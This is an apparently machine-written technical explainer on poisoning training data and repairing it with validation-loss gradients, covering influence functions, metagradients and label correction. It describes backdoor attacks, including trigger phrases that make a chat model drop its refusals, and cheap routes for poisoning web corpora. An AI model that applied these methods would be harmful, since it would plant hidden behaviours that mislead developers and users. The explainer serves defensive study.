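# Repairing poisoned training data with the gradient of a validation loss

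## Poisoned training data and the idea of repairing it before training

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves, sometimes in general and sometimes only on inputs the attacker chooses. It has happened outside laboratories. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations with users, picked up offensive statements from them. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which organisations feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

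One family of defences works on the training data itself. These defences measure the model's performance on a small set of checked examples and use calculus to relate that performance to each training example.

### Training, loss and gradient

An image classifier or a language model is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training sets them. For each example the *loss* measures how far the model's output lies from the wanted one. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so that a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. With examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and parameters $\theta$, training looks for the parameters that make the average loss small:

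$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i;\theta)$$

Nobody can solve directly for the parameters that minimize a large network's training loss, so the training program lowers the loss gradually. For each batch of examples, it computes the *gradient*, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Every example therefore has some effect on the final parameters, and the procedure treats poisoned examples the same way as clean ones.

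Language models are trained in more than one stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters and continues training on a much smaller dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. Post-training covers fine-tuning and any other stages after pretraining.

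Developers split their data into three sets. They use the training set to update the model's parameters, and they compute the loss on the validation set to choose between versions of the model or decide when to stop training. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to score the final model. The defences discussed here also use the validation loss to decide which training examples to keep. Because the validation set has influenced those decisions, it can no longer give an unbiased score, so these defences need a separate test set as well.

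### What attackers put into the data

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the error rate on all inputs. A *targeted attack* makes the model misclassify one or a few chosen inputs, which the attacker does not alter. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input carries a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the *trigger*. Attacks with any of these aims can also be sorted by whether the attacker changes the labels, the inputs, or both, as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does.

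Wrong labels are the simplest case. Suppose a training set for street signs contains photographs of stop signs labelled as speed limits. Enough of them will shift the classifier's boundary between the two classes, so that it mistakes real stop signs for speed limits. Flipping labels at random does much less damage than choosing carefully which ones to flip. Finding the most damaging set of flips is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known, so attackers use heuristics.

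Training data can be poisoned even when every label is correct. In such a *clean-label attack*, the attacker alters only the inputs. Goldblum and colleagues describe an early example against the spam filter SpamBayes, in which the attacker sends spam containing many words from ordinary correspondence. The messages are correctly labeled as spam, so a filter trained on them learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and gives legitimate mail a higher spam score.

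Clean-label attacks become harder to spot when they are also targeted. Say the attacker wants one particular photograph of a dog, $x_t$, to come out as a frog. In the method known as feature collision the attacker takes a real frog picture $x_b$ and looks for a slightly altered version $x_p$:

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the internal description that a pretrained network computes for a picture. The first term brings the poisoned picture's description close to the dog's, and the second keeps the picture looking like the original frog. A person who checks the example sees a frog with the label "frog". After training on several of these, the model classifies pictures with similar descriptions as frogs, including the unaltered dog photograph. According to Goldblum and colleagues, however, the attack often fails when the attacker does not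 know the target model's architecture and training settings.

The standard backdoor example is BadNets, a 2017 attack that Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, take as their starting point. The attacker stamps a small square on a few training images and gives them all the same wrong label. The trained model then gives that label to almost any image with the square on it and classifies the rest normally. Researchers describe such a model with two numbers. Let $f_\theta$ now stand for the whole model, and $T(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger added. Then

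$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f_\theta(x) = y], \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{attacker}}]$$

*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. A model with a successful backdoor has both a high ASR and high accuracy on clean inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. A trigger can be a patch, a word, a writing style or a pair of glasses. Clean-label backdoors also exist.

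Each example in a language model's instruction data is a question with an answer, and the answer can be poisoned. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chat model on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful questions followed by refusals, and harmful questions that contained a trigger phrase and were followed by harmful answers. The resulting model refused harmful requests unless they contained the trigger phrase.

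A model can lose refusals without a trigger, or even an attacker. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish backdoors from what they call safety alignment drift, a general shift in what the model refuses. In their tests, entirely benign fine-tuning examples could cause this drift.

### Who can reach the data, and how few examples suffice

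Anyone who can put text or pictures on the web may be able to get them into a pretraining corpus. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways to do this. Some data sets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and change what they serve. Others are built from periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, so an attacker can time an edit to appear in the snapshot before a volunteer reverts it. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) repeats an estimate that using the first method to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image collection, would cost about $60.

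Attackers may also be able to poison training data through comment sections. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found comment systems on 3.4% of sampled web pages. They inserted comments into stored copies of pages and posted nothing on live sites. Text extraction kept about 72% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the filters that developers apply to web text. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 0.13% of pages. The estimate is generous because it counts every page with a comment system as open to the attacker, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of a modern corpus, 0.067%. They also found that advertisements would not work, because their content does not reach the extracted text.

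Fine-tuning data are harder for an attacker to reach because developers usually assemble them privately. But developers often use outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could be one of them. They add that few people have studied how practical this would be.

In October 2025, a study by Souly and colleagues, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, undermined the practice of measuring the poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. That measure had made large models look safe, because 0.1% of a huge corpus is a huge amount of text. The team pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

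Training on 100 poisoned documents did not implant the backdoor, but training on 250 did at every model size, even though they made up only 0.0035% of the training tokens (the word pieces that a model reads) for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed also barely changed the attack success rate.

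It is easy to read too much into the figure of 250, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and the team measured it straight after pretraining, without checking whether it would survive post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

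Work from 2026 fills in part of this, and the number of poisoned examples needed varies considerably. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) again found, across 161 fine-tuning runs, that the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share of the data did not, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed the harder question of post-training. They poisoned only the pretraining text, used a clean post-training pipeline to turn the models into software agents, and tested whether the agents would take an action the attacker had chosen.

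At a poisoning rate of 0.1% the backdoor survived. In the setting most favourable to the attack, their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, took the action on more than nine in ten triggered prompts, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeded. With a less effective trigger the figure was about one in ten. They also tried that weaker trigger with 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, and the success rate fell to 1.4% by the same measure, in a single training run. So the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor may well be nearly constant, but that number depends on the behaviour, the trigger and what happens to the model afterwards.

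It is not yet clear whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often with each increase in model size, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues found roughly the opposite when they poisoned models to prefer one company over its rival, with no trigger. After clean instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two results need not conflict, because learning a triggered action is different from learning a mild preference. Neither experiment used models close to the size of a frontier model.

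*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies general damage instead, measuring how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text after training on data that includes corrupted text with no hidden purpose. The damage follows an approximate power law in the *share* of corrupted tokens, so adding clean data reduces it. Adding clean data does little against a backdoor, and filtering out most of the poisoned documents may not stop one either. A filter that catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents leaves 250, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor.

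### The defender's position and the repair

Cinà and colleagues list four things a defender may have: the training data, a separate clean validation set, control over training, and the model's parameters. Here, the defender is a developer about to train or fine-tune a model, who has the training data, including any poison, but not the final model. The developer does not know whether there is an attack, what kind it is, which examples carry it, or what the trigger looks like. Checking every example is impractical at this scale, but the developer can check a few hundred or a few thousand.

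That is a narrower situation than defence against poisoning in general. Someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger has no data to repair, and data repair does not help against an attacker who edits a model's parameters directly. But when the defender does have the training data, the attacker must commit to the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then study them for as long as the budget allows. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason.

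To repair poisoned data, a defender first trains a model on the data as they are and measures its loss on the *trusted set*, a small collection of examples that someone has checked. For each training example, the defender then works out whether giving it slightly more weight, or changing its label or content, would raise or lower that loss after full training. Finally, the defender relabels, down-weights or removes the examples that raise the loss, and trains again on the result.

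The middle step uses the *validation gradient*, which is the derivative of the loss on the trusted set (the *validation loss*) with respect to one training example's weight, label or content, taken through the whole of training. Choosing the edits is a two-level problem, or *bilevel optimisation*, because the value of each choice depends on the outcome of a training run. An attack that Cinà and colleagues trace to 2012 uses a gradient of this kind to adjust poisoned examples until the validation error is as large as possible. The defence uses the gradient to reduce the validation loss instead.

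These methods have no single name. Papers call them data debugging when the aim is to find faulty records, hyper-cleaning when it is to correct labels, reweighting when it is to weight examples during training, and data selection when it is to choose a good subset. The trusted set is also called the base set, verified set or trusted items, and the validation gradient is also called the hypergradient or metagradient. Cinà and colleagues use *training data sanitisation* for removing examples before training. Methods that adjust weights during training are closer to what they call robust training.

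## How the validation gradient scores a training example

To compute the validation gradient, a defender first puts an adjustable weight $w_i$ on each training example $z_i$. A weight of 1 leaves the example as it was, a weight of 0 removes it, and a weight of 2 has the same effect on the training loss as adding a second copy.

### The bilevel problem

Let $v_1, \dots, v_m$ be the examples in the trusted set. There are now two losses, a weighted one for training and a plain average for validation:

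$$L(\theta, w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta), \qquad V(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(v_j;\theta)$$

The defender looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; V(\theta^*(w)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta, w)$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training, and $\theta^*(w)$ denotes the parameters it produces when the examples have weights $w$. The outer problem is choosing the weights. Since $w$ does not appear in $V$, the weights affect the validation loss only through the trained parameters.

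Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, use this formulation for training sets that contain noise or an adversary's changes. They also divide the training loss by the sum of the weights, which doesn't change where its minimum is. They note that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when the outer loss is linear and the inner one quadratic, so practical methods start from initial weights, usually equal, and adjust them by gradient descent. The same formulation covers removing examples. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes data selection as a hard version of reweighting, in which an unselected example has weight 0.

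### Four numbers, one of them poisoned

Suppose the training set is the four values 1, 1, 1 and 9, where 9 is the poison, and the trusted set is the single value 1. The model is one number $\theta$, and its loss on a value $x$ is $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$. Training then has an exact solution, the weighted mean, and so does its derivative:

$$\theta^*(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial w_i} = \frac{x_i - \theta^*}{\sum_k w_k}$$

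With equal weights, the mean is 3 and the validation loss is $\tfrac12(3-1)^2 = 2$. Extra weight on a clean value moves the mean at a rate of $(1-3)/4 = -0.5$, and extra weight on the poison moves it at $(9-3)/4 = 1.5$. The validation loss rises at a rate of $3 - 1 = 2$ as the mean grows. Multiplying each of the first two rates by this one gives the validation gradient, which is −1 for each clean value and +3 for the poison.

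A gradient step subtracts a multiple of these derivatives from the weights. With a step size of 0.2, the weight on each clean value rises to 1.2 and the weight on the poison drops to 0.4. The new mean is $(3 \times 1.2 + 0.4 \times 9)/4 = 1.8$, and the loss is 0.32. The table shows the next step.

| | Weight of each clean value | Weight of the poison | Mean | Validation loss | Derivative, clean | Derivative, poison |
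|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | +3 |
| After one step | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.32 | −0.16 | +1.44 |
| After two steps | 1.23 | 0.11 | 1.24 | 0.03 | −0.01 | +0.48 |

The derivatives change as the weights do, so the defender has to recompute them after every step. Predictions from the first set of derivatives quickly become inaccurate as the change in weight grows. They predict that reducing the poison's weight from 1 to 0 would lower the loss from 2 to −1, which is impossible for a squared error. The true loss after removal is 0. They also predict that removing a clean value would raise the loss to 3, but it actually rises to about 3.56. In both cases the derivative correctly predicts whether the loss rises or falls, but not by how much.

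### The inverse-Hessian formula

Although a neural network has no such formula for $\theta^*(w)$, the implicit function theorem gives its derivative, from the one fact that is available about $\theta^*(w)$: at a minimum of the training loss, the gradient of that loss is zero. Write $g_i = \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i;\theta^*)$ for the gradient of example $i$ and $g_V = \nabla_\theta V(\theta^*)$ for the gradient of the validation loss. Then for every choice of weights

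$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, g_k = 0$$

Now raise $w_i$ slightly. The sum changes directly, because $g_i$ counts for more, and indirectly, because the parameters move and every $g_k$ changes with them. The two changes must cancel for the sum to stay at zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,g_i + H\,\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial w_i} = 0, \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k \nabla^2_\theta\, \ell(z_k;\theta^*)$$

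$H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It records how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the movement of the parameters and applying the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial w_i} = -\frac{1}{n}\; g_V^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

In the example with four numbers, $H = 1$ and $g_V = 2$. The training gradient is $3 - 1 = 2$ for a clean value and $3 - 9 = -6$ for the poison. The formula gives $-\tfrac14 \times 2 \times 2 = -1$ for the clean value and $-\tfrac14 \times 2 \times (-6) = +3$ for the poison, as before.

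At equal weights this is the *influence function*, apart from the factor $1/n$. The idea comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. They add an extra weight $\varepsilon$ to one example on top of its ordinary share of $1/n$, so that $w_i = 1 + n\varepsilon$, and differentiate at $\varepsilon = 0$:

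$$\frac{dV}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = n\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial w_i}\Big|_{w=1} = -\,g_V^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

Removing the example corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$. (Some later papers leave out the minus sign, so that a positive score marks a helpful example.) Koh and Liang also handle edits to an example by moving weight from the old version to the new one, which replaces $g_i$ with the difference of the two gradients. This covers changes to inputs and labels. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) uses the same theorem to look for wrong labels.

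The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that $H$ is invertible there. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large parameters meets both conditions, and the formula works well for it. Koh and Liang trained such a model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and picked a test image that it got wrong. They removed the 500 training images with the largest scores one at a time, retraining the model after each removal. The predicted changes in the test image's loss closely matched the actual changes.

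### Looking one step ahead

Most of the expense is in $H^{-1}$. A much cheaper calculation looks only one training step ahead. From the current parameters $\theta$, a step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ leads to $\theta' = \theta - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i w_i g_i$, where the gradients are now those at $\theta$. The derivative of the validation loss after that step is

$$\frac{\partial V(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\frac{\eta}{n}\,\nabla V(\theta')^\top g_i \;\approx\; -\frac{\eta}{n}\; g_V^\top g_i$$

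The last expression is a dot product between the trusted set's gradient and the example's gradient. If the two point in similar directions, a training step on the example also lowers the validation loss, so the example should get more weight. The defender needs one gradient for the trusted set and one for each training example, but no second derivatives, and can compute the score before training finishes. Learned reweighting repeats this calculation for every batch during training.

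Compared with the full formula, the dot product has $\eta$ times the identity matrix where $H^{-1}$ stood. A standard expansion shows what that leaves out:

$$H^{-1} = \eta \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (I - \eta H)^k$$

The expansion holds when gradient descent is a contraction, meaning that each step brings any two starting points closer together. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo, 2023) makes the same assumption to guarantee that the validation gradient exists. The term with exponent $k$ describes what remains of a small change to the parameters after $k$ more training steps. The one-step approximation keeps only the first term.

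The dropped terms can change the sign of the score. Suppose a model has two parameters, and its training loss is steep in the first (curvature 10) and nearly flat in the second (curvature 0.1). Let the trusted set's gradient be $(1, 1)$ and the example's gradient be $(1, -0.5)$. The dot product is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the example looks helpful. With $\eta = 0.1$, later training immediately cancels the push along the steep direction, because the other examples' gradients pull that parameter back. They barely correct the push along the flat direction, so the harm adds up with each step. By the third step the sum is $1 - 0.5\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.98) \approx -0.49$, and over a full training run it approaches −49, so the example is harmful despite its positive one-step score.

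Koh and Liang found the same failure on real data. They trained logistic regression to separate the digit 7 from the digit 1 and scored the training images against a test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so the sign of the dot product depends only on whether the labels match. Many of the harmful images were actually 7s. A defender therefore could not use the sign of such a score to separate a clean-label poison from the honest examples of its class. Deep networks have richer gradients than a linear model on raw pixels, so the failure may be less complete there.

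Even one gradient per example takes a lot of computation for a large pool of text. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses only the gradient at the model's output layer, which doesn't require a backward pass through the network. This cut the arithmetic for computing the gradient features by a factor of 9.7 in supervised fine-tuning, and models trained on the selected data did about as well as with full gradients. The two kinds of gradient agreed on the selected batches as a whole, but they sometimes ranked individual examples differently. That is good enough for choosing useful data, but finding a few hundred poisoned documents depends on the individual ranks.

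Many implementations also divide each gradient by its length so that a few examples with huge gradients don't dominate, as *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains. The score then no longer estimates the derivative. In the example with four numbers, normalising would give the poison and the clean values scores of equal size and opposite sign, so the scores would no longer show that the poison does three times as much damage.

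### Approximating the inverse Hessian

Researchers have tried three ways to approximate the full derivative on large models. According to *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025), early work in deep learning either approximated the implicit formula or differentiated through a shortened training run, and the most recent methods need only ordinary gradients.

The Hessian in the implicit formula is impractical to store, even for a small language model. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, has a Hessian with about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ entries, or some 60 petabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang avoid writing the matrix down by using only its products with vectors. Computing each product takes about as long as computing an ordinary gradient, and an iterative solver can find $s = H^{-1} g_V$ from these products alone. The score of each training example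 is then $-\frac1n\, s^\top g_i$. A defender needs to solve for $s$ only once, because the trusted set has a single average gradient and the same $s$ is used to score every training example. Koh and Liang's faster solver uses the expansion above and replaces $H$ in each term with the Hessian of one training example drawn at random.

For language models, a common choice is K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer and represents each layer's block as a product of two small matrices that are easy to invert. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) notes that researchers have used influence functions on models with 50 billion parameters. At that size, storing or recomputing a gradient for every training example is a separate bottleneck from inverting the Hessian, according to *LoRIF* (2026).

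The formula can fail in practice because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. At such a point, the Hessian can have directions of zero or negative curvature. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) follows the usual remedy, which is to substitute a related matrix that never has negative curvature and add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal. Adding the constant, called damping, makes the matrix invertible, but it also moves the result towards the plain dot product, because for large $\lambda$ the inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by $\lambda$. In the two-parameter example, any $\lambda$ above 9.8 brings back the wrong sign.

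*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* reports that influence functions in neural networks approximate the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly the effect of reweighting an example while a penalty keeps the model's parameters and outputs close to their present values. It may still be useful for ranking examples, but it differs from the effect of retraining from scratch, which is what the defender intends to do. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) adds that the iterative estimates lose some information and that other researchers found them unreliable on larger models.

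Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence scores against retraining. They trained one model on the full data, then removed all training sentences with a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained a second model without them. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences must have taught it, so a good score should rank them highly. They compared K-FAC, the plain dot product and a third approximation on GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but did not always have the property itself. A defender who deletes the top-ranked examples should therefore expect to lose some clean ones.

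### Differentiating through training

The second route drops the assumption that training reaches a minimum. A training run is a long computation made of differentiable steps, so a program can apply the chain rule to the run as it actually happened. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, call the result the metagradient. Let $s_t$ be the state of training after $t$ steps (the parameters and whatever else the optimiser keeps), and let $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, w)$ describe one update. After $N$ steps

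$$\frac{dV}{dw} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} A_t\, \frac{\partial h_{t-1}(s_{t-1}, w)}{\partial w}, \qquad A_N = \frac{\partial V}{\partial s_N}, \quad A_t = A_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t(s_t, w)}{\partial s_t}$$

$A_t$ measures how sensitive the final validation loss is to the state at step $t$. The program works backwards from the end of training, one step at a time, and at each step adds the effect the weights had there. One backward sweep gives the derivatives for all the examples.

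Going backwards requires the old states, but there are too many to store. For a model with two billion parameters trained with Adam, which keeps two running averages per parameter, one state takes about 24 gigabytes and a thousand take 24 terabytes. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, stores only a few states and recomputes the others when it needs them. It splits a run of $N$ steps into $k$ segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then splits the last segment in the same way, and repeats this until the remaining piece is short enough to hold in memory. This requires storing about $k \log_k N$ states and as much computation as $1 + \log_k N$ training runs. For 1,024 steps, $k = 2$ requires about 20 stored states and 11 runs, while $k = 32$ requires about 64 states and 3 runs. The replayed steps must match the originals exactly, so the order of the data and every other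 random choice must stay fixed.

The metagradient from REPLAY is exact, but it was still mostly useless for ordinary training procedures, and Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite values. They attribute this to the validation loss being a very jagged function of the training data, so that the slope at one point is a poor guide to how the loss behaves a short distance away. They therefore devised a smoothness test that needs three training runs: one on the original data, one with a small random change to the data, and one with twice that change. A parameter counts towards smoothness if it moves in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third, and it is weighted by how far it moves overall. The score runs from −1 to 1.

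Engstrom and colleagues raised this smoothness score on a small image classifier by widening the network, moving its normalisation layers in front of the nonlinear ones, and shrinking the final outputs. The smoothest versions were slightly less accurate, but following the metagradient worked much better on them. A defender controls the training procedure and can make such changes. An attacker in a laboratory can make them too, and can then climb the same gradient to make the model worse. By altering 2.5% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, Engstrom and colleagues cut test accuracy from 92% to 78%. The altered images also reduced accuracy under an ordinary, non-smooth training procedure, but only to 82.6%. This suggests scores from a smooth procedure partly carry over to another one.

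Engstrom and colleagues choose training data by adjusting how many copies of each example the training set contains. They train a model, compute the metagradient with respect to a tiny extra weight on each example at one chosen step, and use only the signs. In a random subset of the examples, they remove one copy of each example with a positive derivative and add one copy of each with a negative derivative, then train again. On DataComp-small, a contest in which entrants choose the data for a model of images and captions and everything else is fixed, their method beat the previous best by about as much as that method beat no filtering.

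The gains were smaller on instruction data for Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 35.2% with all the data to 36.7% on a set of reasoning tasks, and from 41.2% to 42.5% on a test of general knowledge. LESS, an earlier method that ranks examples by gradient similarity, reached 35.2% and 41.8%. Engstrom and colleagues also saw signs of overfitting, which is to be expected when 270,679 adjustable counts are fitted to only a handful of target examples. They used the metagradient to select data and to poison it, but did not try using it to remove poison.

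The computation required limits the method to fairly small models for now. Differentiating through a training step requires a backward pass over a backward pass, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass and isn't supported by the fast software that developers use for normal training. The largest models in the experiments had two billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues left methods of this kind out of their comparison because they scale badly to many separate queries, but a defender avoids that problem because a repair has only one query, the validation loss.

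### Doing without second derivatives

Both approaches so far use second derivatives somewhere. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ScaleBiO*, use none. They train two copies of the model side by side. One copy, with parameters $u$, minimises only the weighted training loss. The other, with parameters $\theta$, minimises the validation loss plus a large multiple $\alpha$ of the training loss:

$$\min_{w,\,\theta}\;\max_{u}\;\; V(\theta) + \alpha\,\bigl[L(\theta, w) - L(u, w)\bigr]$$

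The bracket is the amount by which $\theta$ falls short of properly trained parameters. A large $\alpha$ makes any shortfall expensive, so $\theta$ has to stay close to what training on the weighted data would produce, with a slight pull towards the trusted set. If the weights are per example, the derivative for one of them is

$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\,\bigl[\ell(z_i;\theta) - \ell(z_i;u)\bigr]$$

An example loses weight when the copy of the model pulled towards the trusted set fits it worse than the other copy does. Computing this takes two evaluations of the ordinary loss, one for each copy.

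In the four-number example, the exact scores are −1 for a clean value and +3 for the poison. With $\alpha = 10$, the plain copy settles at 3 and the other at about 2.82, and the formula gives −0.87 and +2.77. With $\alpha = 100$, it gives −0.99 and +2.98. Pan and colleagues prove that the approximation's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\alpha$, and they used 10 in their small experiments and 100 in the large ones. But $\alpha$ cannot be arbitrarily large, because the two copies become nearly identical and $\alpha$ multiplies any noise from training on random batches along with the small difference between their losses.

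The proof that the method converges assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, and a language model's is not. Even with that assumption, the guarantee is weak, because halving the remaining gradient takes 128 times as many steps in the worst case.

Pan and colleagues used the method to reweight fine-tuning data for Qwen-2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on eight H100 graphics processors. The largest model used with earlier bilevel methods in their comparison had 1.5 billion. Their experiments took about 6,000 processor-hours in total. The reweighted model scored 87.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% when all data sources had equal weight. LESS and one other rival method ran out of memory on a model of that size.

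Those weights apply to whole data sources, of which there were 10 in the mathematics experiments and 18 in another set. Pan and colleagues tested the removal of bad data on GPT-2 small. They mixed 1,000 clean instruction examples with 9,000 whose answers they had replaced with a full stop, and the method pushed the weight of the bad examples close to zero. But the clean and bad examples were already in separate sources, so the method had only two weights to learn. If an attacker scattered 250 documents through a large and otherwise good source, the method could not separate them from the good documents, because they would all share one weight. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) also learns weights for groups of examples, in data for aligning language models. The formula allows a weight for every example, and SEAL, a method for fine-tuning data, learns to rank individual examples.

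The learned weights also depend on the model. Given the same 18 sources, Pan and colleagues' method put 71% of the weight on one collection of chat logs for Llama-3-8B, but 95% on a different dataset for Qwen-2-7B. The weights from Llama-3-8B slightly improved Llama-3-70B, a larger model in the same family, from 7.85 to 8.05 on a ten-point scale. Scoring data with a small model to save money therefore looks safer within a model family than across families.

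## What the repair changes: labels, weights or membership

A defender can use the validation gradient to find the training examples that raise the loss on the trusted set. If one of them is a photograph of a stop sign labeled "speed limit", the defender can correct the label, reduce the example's weight, delete the example or alter the picture.

### Four ways to edit an example

Correcting the label keeps the most information. If 40 of 100 photographs of stop signs are mislabelled, correcting them gives the model 100 good examples, while deleting them leaves 60. But a correction only helps if the label is the faulty part and the defender picks the right new one. It can't repair the frog pictures in a feature-collision attack, because their labels are already right.

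A defender can reduce an example's weight without knowing what is wrong with the example, and can easily undo the change. But a wrong label stays in the data and still pushes the model in the wrong direction, though less strongly. Deleting the example removes that effect, along with anything useful in the example. Altering the picture could in principle remove a trigger and keep everything else, but a picture has thousands of numbers to change, compared with one for a label.

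A single training loss covers labels, weights and deletion. Give example $i$ a separate weight $W_{ik}$ for each class $k$ that it might belong to:

$$L(\theta, W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k} W_{ik}\,\ell(x_i, k;\theta)$$

At the start, $W_{ik}$ is 1 for the label in the data, $y_i$, and 0 for every other class. Reweighting changes only $W_{iy_i}$, deletion sets it to zero, and relabelling moves the weight from $y_i$ to another class. The validation loss has a derivative with respect to each $W_{ik}$, so a defender can compare these edits. For a stop sign labelled "speed limit", the derivative might be +3 for "speed limit" and −2 for "stop sign". To first order, deleting the example then lowers the validation loss by 3, and relabelling it as "stop sign" lowers the loss by 5. For a picture too blurred to recognise, the derivative might be +3 for the given label and +1 for the best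 alternative. Deletion still lowers the loss by 3, but relabelling lowers it by only 2. These are linear estimates, so the defender has to retrain to learn the real effect.

### Correcting labels with DUTI

Zhang and colleagues built DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items), a method for correcting labels. It looks for the smallest set of label changes that makes the trained model predict the trusted items correctly. The model must also fit the changed training labels, which rules out corrections that contradict one another.

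Trying every combination is hopeless, since 400 images in ten classes have $10^{400}$ possible labellings. DUTI therefore replaces each label with a set of probabilities $\delta_{ik}$ over the classes, which can change smoothly, and minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j\,\ell(v_j;\theta) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k \delta_{ik}\,\ell(x_i,k;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-\delta_{iy_i}\bigr)$$

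where $\theta$ is the result of training on the labels $\delta$. The first term is the loss on the trusted items, each multiplied by the expert's confidence $c_j$ in it. The second is the loss on the proposed training labels. The third charges a price $\gamma$ for probability that moves away from an original label, so a high price keeps the number of changes small.

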